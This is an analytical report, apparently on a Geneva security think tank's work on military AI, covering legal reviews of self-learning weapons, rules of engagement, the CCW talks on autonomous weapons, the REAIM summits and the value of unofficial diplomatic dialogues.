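In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose applying to AI a test from states' legal reviews of cyber weapons. Programmers often alter cyber weapons for a particular target, so lawyers have already had to decide when an altered weapon counts as new. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, significant changes require a new review, but minor ones, which don't affect how the weapon operates, do not.

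Suppose an army has approved a drone whose software recognises tanks. A later update steadies the video without affecting which objects the drone attacks, so it is minor. The manufacturer then retrains the software to recognise lorries as well. Civilians drive lorries and very rarely drive tanks, so the lawyers must ask whether the drone can tell a military lorry from a civilian one. This change is significant, so the army needs a new review before it uses the new version. If another country buys the drone, it must do its own review, whatever the seller's lawyers found.

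Software that keeps learning in the field is harder to deal with because each adjustment may be minor, but a hundred of them can produce a drone that differs significantly from the one lawyers examined. Vestner and Borgesano acknowledge that the line between minor and significant changes is difficult to draw in practice. An army could repeat its original tests at fixed intervals and treat any marked shift in the errors as significant, but the tests would need to resemble combat, and Vestner and Borgesano say such tests are hard to build.

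AI changes the content of a legal review as well as its timing. Normally, reviewers ask whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully at all, and the commander judges each attack. Vestner and Rossi argued in an earlier article, also titled *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, that if software makes part of that judgement, reviewers have to test whether it follows the law of targeting. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* goes further and recommends involving lawyers throughout a system's life, since even a thorough Article 36 review leaves out wider ethical questions.

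Vestner also proposes using rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force, to regulate military AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that they suit AI because commanders can write them for one mission and change them as it develops. The rules can restrict a system to certain areas or tasks, set how closely a human must supervise it, and require a commander to consult a lawyer. They can also specify when an algorithm has changed enough to need another review. In the drone example, they could forbid attacks on lorries until the lawyers had finished their review.

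Using rules of engagement to control military AI is one of the Centre's most practical ideas, because armies already have the lawyers and are used to obeying such rules. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), which reports on an expert workshop, agrees that the rules remain fundamental but finds that AI needs more tailored guidance. Even well-drafted rules can't do much to reassure a country's enemies, though they may restrain its own soldiers, because states usually keep them secret and can change them overnight.

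Vestner (2026), in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization*, expects AI to change the law of targeting itself by making some of its elements more objective. That law requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can plausibly help estimate civilian harm, for example by counting the people who normally use a building. It can't determine how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, because harm and advantage have no common unit.

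This is in some tension with the Centre's other work. Rickli warned in his SIPRI chapter that algorithms reproduce the biases of their data in ways the operator can't see. If every commander uses the same program, their estimates will become more consistent, and in that sense more objective, even if they are all wrong in the same direction.

### Cognitive warfare and neurotechnology

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to gain an advantage by changing how an adversary's population or leaders perceive events and make decisions. Rickli and Knappe, who speak of "weapons of mass disinformation", expect AI agents to make it cheaper. An agent could profile people through social media, write a message to suit each of them, spread it and adjust it to the response, with no human involved. A decade ago a large campaign needed a "troll factory" full of staff, but one person with generative AI can already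 run such a campaign.

The demonstrated effects are more modest. A Russian operation known as the Pravda network published propaganda for AI models to absorb, and chatbots repeated its false narratives in 33% of the cases that researchers assessed. Early in the war in Ukraine, according to Rickli and Mantellassi, a fake video showed Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, but it was crude and the Ukrainian authorities and public soon exposed it. These cases show that propagandists can produce and place falsehoods cheaply, but a comparison with weapons of mass destruction would also need evidence of how many people changed their minds.

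Neurotechnology, which records or alters brain activity, is further from battlefield use. Brain-computer interfaces turn brain signals into commands for a machine, and some paralysed patients can already use one to move a cursor. Rickli and Mantellassi predicted in 2024 that these interfaces and generative AI would help make subversion a more common tool of war, but they offered no example from Ukraine. Two years later, Rickli and Knappe still listed the combination of AI agents and neurotechnology as a subject needing more research.

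The Centre's researchers have published more specialised work on the subject since 2023, when Chavarriaga, then a Polymath fellow, wrote on it with Rickli and Mantellassi. Jolivet published a paper on brain interfaces and drones in August 2025, and a chapter on defence neurotechnology appeared in June 2026. The military forecasts combine two different abilities. Reading a simple command from a willing patient is an established technique, but changing an unwilling enemy's beliefs through a device would require access to that person's brain. For the foreseeable future, it will be much easier to spread propaganda through people's phones.

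### Who reads this work?

Little public evidence shows how many people read these papers. The Centre's most-viewed journal article of 2025, in *Connections*, had roughly 2,400 views. That is respectable for a specialist journal, but some viewers may have read little of the article, and *Connections* belongs to the Partnership for Peace Consortium, in which Rickli co-chairs a working group.

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium includes the paper on agentic AI in its list of publications on AI. Stanford University's CISAC has a page, *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, that reproduces the opening of Vestner's article. Stanford is also a partner in the Centre's project on defence innovation. Neither the list nor the page cites the work as a source, so they show that it circulates among specialists but not that anyone has relied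 on its arguments.

The acknowledgements in the agentic AI paper are a better sign of serious attention. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and John Mallery, a computer scientist at MIT, commented on a draft. Outside institutions, including SIPRI and the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, have also published work by the Centre's researchers.

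## What part does the Centre play in diplomacy on military AI?

The Centre brings officials and experts together, briefs them and speaks at official meetings, but it doesn't negotiate. Only states can adopt a text. States discuss military AI mainly in two forums, the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In June 2026 they began a broader discussion at the UN.

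### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty from 1980. Its members restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, by adding protocols, and they last did so in 2003. In 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision.

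In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the results in a draft that his team kept revising. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This wording is provisional because the group works on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". In September 2026 some 130 states reached an agreement in Geneva that Diemer's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) described as a first success.

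The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what the group should do next. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported on two proposals made in October. Both went further than the mandate that the conference adopted:

| | Task | Intended result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of seven states, October | Negotiate for 25 days | Draft protocol | 2027 |
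| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair, 23 October | Negotiate for 15 days a year | Draft protocol | 2027–28 |
| Review Conference, 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument | Binding protocol or non-binding framework, to be decided later | 2027–28 |

A stronger mandate had wide support. On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution that called for negotiations. Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Under the consensus rule, their opposition prevailed even though campaigners had recorded 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument.

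Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). He and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the group must now draft an instrument, not only its elements. But the states that would not promise a treaty can still refuse to adopt one in 2028.

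The Centre's best-documented contribution to these talks is a statement at the GGE's first session of 2024, which urged states to clarify what human control the use of autonomous weapons requires under international humanitarian law. This is a central problem for the drafters. Thöni expects the next two years to settle which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states can permit under conditions, and human control is an obvious candidate for such a condition. The ICRC and many states also want rules on human control, so even if a final text includes one, that won't show the Centre was responsible.

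Outsiders can sometimes comment on the drafting itself. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in den Bosch held an online consultation in January 2026 with observers, a category that includes civil society groups and international organisations, and took them through his changes to the text. Observers can therefore suggest wording directly to him, but the states decide whether it stays in the text.

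Thöni, who presided over the conference as a Swiss diplomat, also sits on the bureau of the Centre's Foundation Council. This gives the Centre's staff a well-informed person to ask, but it is not evidence that the Centre influenced the outcome. The Council's members are divided on the subject and include the United States and Belarus, which voted against the October resolution, and Austria, Belgium and Ireland, which belonged to the group of seven that led the push for a binding protocol. The Centre would therefore find it hard to campaign for either side.

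### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and decision support, and companies and researchers attend alongside governments. Their declarations are voluntary, and no one can veto them.

Support from the major powers has fallen. The United States, China and dozens of other states endorsed the 2023 call to action. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of some 80 participating states signed the recommendations (Ermert 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), and neither the United States nor China was among them. The recommendations asked governments, among other things, to assess the risks of military AI in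 more detail. Since most participating states did not endorse even this mild request, the summits are unlikely to produce the stricter rules that the CCW has failed to agree on.

The Centre has used the summits to draw attention to technologies that it thinks governments are neglecting. In 2023 it organised a panel on drone swarms. The speakers included Rickli, Vestner, Scott-Hayward and Chavarriaga, the last two of whom were then fellows of the Polymath Initiative, and outside specialists such as Zachary Kallenborn. In 2024 it ran a workshop with the George C. Marshall Center, a German-American training institute, on the convergence of AI with synthetic biology and neurotechnology. The Centre's team wrote a paper to prepare for the workshop, and its fellows discussed convergence on a panel. Its 2026 session was on agentic AI.

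These topics suit a think tank better than a drafting committee, because delegates who can't agree on rules for a single autonomous weapon are very unlikely to write rules for a swarm, let alone for AI combined with neurotechnology. The sessions may still help officials recognise the problems a technology raises before their armed forces start buying it, which is useful in a field where diplomacy usually starts late.

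### The Geneva meeting of June 2026

The third discussion began when states met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 for "informal exchanges" on AI in the military domain. The General Assembly had asked for these exchanges in resolution 80/58 in December 2025. Under the resolution, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) supports the exchanges and gives the Assembly's disarmament committee a factual summary. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering on the subject as a whole.

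The programme, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with definitions and then followed an AI system from design to withdrawal from service. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave commanders less time to think, making accidental escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States didn't attend. The participants largely agreed only that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly in the autumn.

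In one session, academics and civil society groups shared an hour with UN bodies, regional organisations and industry to present their own projects. The Centre made its clearest contribution six weeks later, when Vestner and Simon Cleobury, who heads its arms control team, argued in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, open to all states, for military AI and related issues. They acknowledge that the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make rules together are obstacles.

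Their proposal would help small states most, because a foreign ministry with two disarmament experts can't follow three overlapping processes. But states that dislike the CCW talks could use a new forum as a reason to postpone decisions there, and a broader agenda would give them more to disagree about. If the new forum also worked by consensus, it would have the same problem that weakened the November mandate.

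### The Geneva Process on AI Principles

In its most ambitious attempt to help governments with military AI, the Centre ran its own project, which set out to clarify what ethical principles for AI in defence mean, how to apply them and how they relate to law. By 2022 several governments and organisations had published such principles, including the US Department of Defense, NATO and the EU, and the GGE had adopted guiding principles on LAWS. The words responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability, governability and lawfulness recur in these documents. GCSP's *The Geneva Process on AI Principles* describes the principles as "few, vague, and heterogenous".

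Two armies could endorse the principle of traceability and still buy very different weapons, because they could interpret it differently. It could mean that engineers must be able to reconstruct why a program identified a lorry as a military target, which would rule out many current systems. It could also mean only that the army keeps a log of who approved a strike, which would rule out almost none.

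The Centre approached the problem from legal, technical, ethical and military perspectives. On 13 and 14 June 2022 it brought together 19 experts, including representatives of NATO, the EU, the ICRC and several states, to identify where the principles touch on public international law, humanitarian law and human rights law. On 29 and 30 November, 25 technical experts from NATO, governments, industry and universities worked through use cases to see how engineers could apply the principles when designing, developing and using a system. It makes sense to consult both groups, because a term like "reliable" needs a definition that has legal meaning and that engineers can test.

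On 15 December 2022, the Centre and the Swiss mission to NATO presented what they had learned at a working breakfast at NATO headquarters. The speakers included Greminger, a NATO legal adviser, and James Appathurai, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges. This was the project's most direct contact with people who could use its results. Vestner later advised a committee of experts that the UN Human Rights Council had asked to study new military technology.

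The public results are mostly a series of nine articles published on *Articles of War*, the Lieber Institute's blog. Chris Jenks and Daniel Trusilo, who had attended the legal workshop, wrote on responsibility under the law of armed conflict and on AI systems whose behaviour their designers did not plan. Other articles covered bias, legal reviews of weapons and the Pentagon's approach. The series also includes Vestner's article on rules of engagement.

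The Geneva Process appears to have ended, at least under that name. The latest event GCSP lists for it is the Seoul summit of September 2024, although Vestner's team has continued to publish on legal reviews and targeting. GCSP doesn't name any government or NATO document that drew on the project, so its only demonstrated results are the meetings and the articles.

The Centre's choice of participants probably limited its reach. The experts at the legal workshop came from Europe, Oceania and the Americas, and most of the documents they set out to clarify were Western. This made the conversation easier, but Western governments already had several places to hold it. China, India and Pakistan are on the Centre's Foundation Council, and other organisations would have found it harder to arrange a discussion of what "responsible" military AI means to those countries' armed forces.

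### Dialogue with China and work on counter-terrorism

In 2025 the Centre held a China–Europe Cyber Dialogue in Beijing, where officials and experts discussed digital policy, cyber security and emerging technologies. The Centre reports that both sides supported more multilateral cooperation and wanted to keep talking despite their disagreements. Diplomats often call such meetings Track 1.5, because officials attend but do not bind their governments.

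The law cluster's group of Chinese and European researchers has produced work that is easier to assess, because anyone can read it and judge whether it avoids the difficult parts. In December 2025 the group published two studies, one on how companies may transfer data between China and Europe and one on when a cyber operation counts as the act of a state. The second question matters because governments often work through hackers they can disown. A state is responsible for its own agencies, and for outsiders who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but lawyers disagree about how much control is enough. A joint study can show which disagreements are about law and which are about facts, though it can't make Beijing accept responsibility for an attack.

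The Centre also held an expert workshop with the Swiss foreign ministry and the UN's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate on the use of AI against terrorism and its effects on human rights and the rule of law. This use is closer to policing than to war, but some of the risks are the same. For example, a program may flag the wrong person and an official may trust the result. The directorate is a useful partner because it visits countries to assess how they carry out the Security Council's counter-terrorism resolutions. If the workshop's ideas entered those assessments, they could reach interior ministries unfamiliar with REAIM.

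The Centre has done less on AI and nuclear weapons. Its arms control team supported a dialogue in 2025 on "AI and nuclear energy", but the title suggests it was about civilian power rather than weapons. The team also held workshops on nuclear deterrence for diplomats in Geneva, and Rickli's cluster spoke at a Pakistani conference on deterrence and emerging technologies. None of these was a dialogue between nuclear powers about AI in their command systems. That is a gap, given that Rickli himself has warned about misperception and many participants in June insisted that humans must decide on any nuclear use. The Centre's Council includes six states with nuclear weapons, so the Centre could at least invite most of the nuclear powers to such a dialogue.

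### How does the Centre compare with UNIDIR?

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is the Centre's closest counterpart in Geneva. It dates from 1980 and is autonomous within the UN. Its whole purpose is disarmament, which is one of many subjects the Centre covers. In June 2026, the same month as the informal exchanges, UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security.

UNIDIR is better placed than the Geneva Centre to support official talks. The General Assembly created it, so its researchers can offer every delegation the same briefing without seeming to speak for a host country. The Geneva Centre has to earn that access for each meeting, often with the help of a Swiss mission, as at NATO. UNIDIR depends heavily on voluntary contributions from governments, which exposes it to outside pressure, but its place in the UN makes it a natural first choice for a diplomat who needs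 neutral advice on military AI.

The Centre can also hold private meetings without the formality of a UN event or the need to give every state equal time. It knows many officers and diplomats personally because it has taught them. With UNIDIR's new centre in operation, another general project on AI principles would add little. Small confidential talks between rivals, for example on AI in nuclear command, would make better use of the Centre's advantages.

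### Do unofficial talks work?

Unofficial talks are useful when official ones are stuck. In November 2026 diplomats spent hours debating whether to use "negotiate" or "elaborate", because either word could commit their governments. In a private meeting, a retired general can admit that a targeting system makes mistakes, or ask what evidence would satisfy the other side, without conceding anything on a government's behalf.

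The history of arms control offers some support. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and memoirs to trace how contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Moscow, including on missile defence. In the 1960s Soviet leaders thought a shield against missiles was plainly a good thing. Western scientists argued, at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere, that it would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet scientists took the argument home, and in 1972 the Soviet and American governments agreed to limit their defences. Cost and technical problems also counted against missile defence, but the scientists gave Soviet officials a reason to see limits as in their own interest.

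In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a less encouraging RAND study of unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, Dalia Dassa Kaye found that the talks changed participants' thinking more than their governments' actions. The talks had less effect on governments because some participants had too little influence at home and others risked their reputations by repeating what they had learned.

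Both studies suggest that a dialogue's influence depends more on whom the participants can reach afterwards than on how many meetings the organiser holds. The Soviet scientists had access to the leadership, and official negotiations later provided a forum for their ideas. The current two-year drafting process on LAWS could take up a good proposal, but it is much less clear that experts at the Geneva dialogues can change minds in the American, Russian or Chinese defence ministries.

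The main objection is that outsiders can't check any of this while it is happening. Evangelista could follow the arguments only because the Soviet Union had collapsed and people were willing to talk. The Centre reports the numbers of rounds and participants, along with favourable comments from people it doesn't name. It also says that in 2025 it put "a number of concrete policy ideas in front of decision-makers", which would be true even if the decision-makers had ignored them. An organiser has good reason to remember an idea that a minister adopted and forget the many that led to nothing. Governments can also exploit the secrecy by sending experts to talk, so that they appear cooperative while they block the official process.

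A funder could still evaluate a confidential dialogue by having an independent evaluator interview participants privately a year or two later and publish only the general findings. For autonomous weapons, a cheaper method would be for the Centre to publish the exact wording it recommends before each GGE session. Successive drafts of the GGE's text are dated, so anyone could then see whether states adopted that wording.
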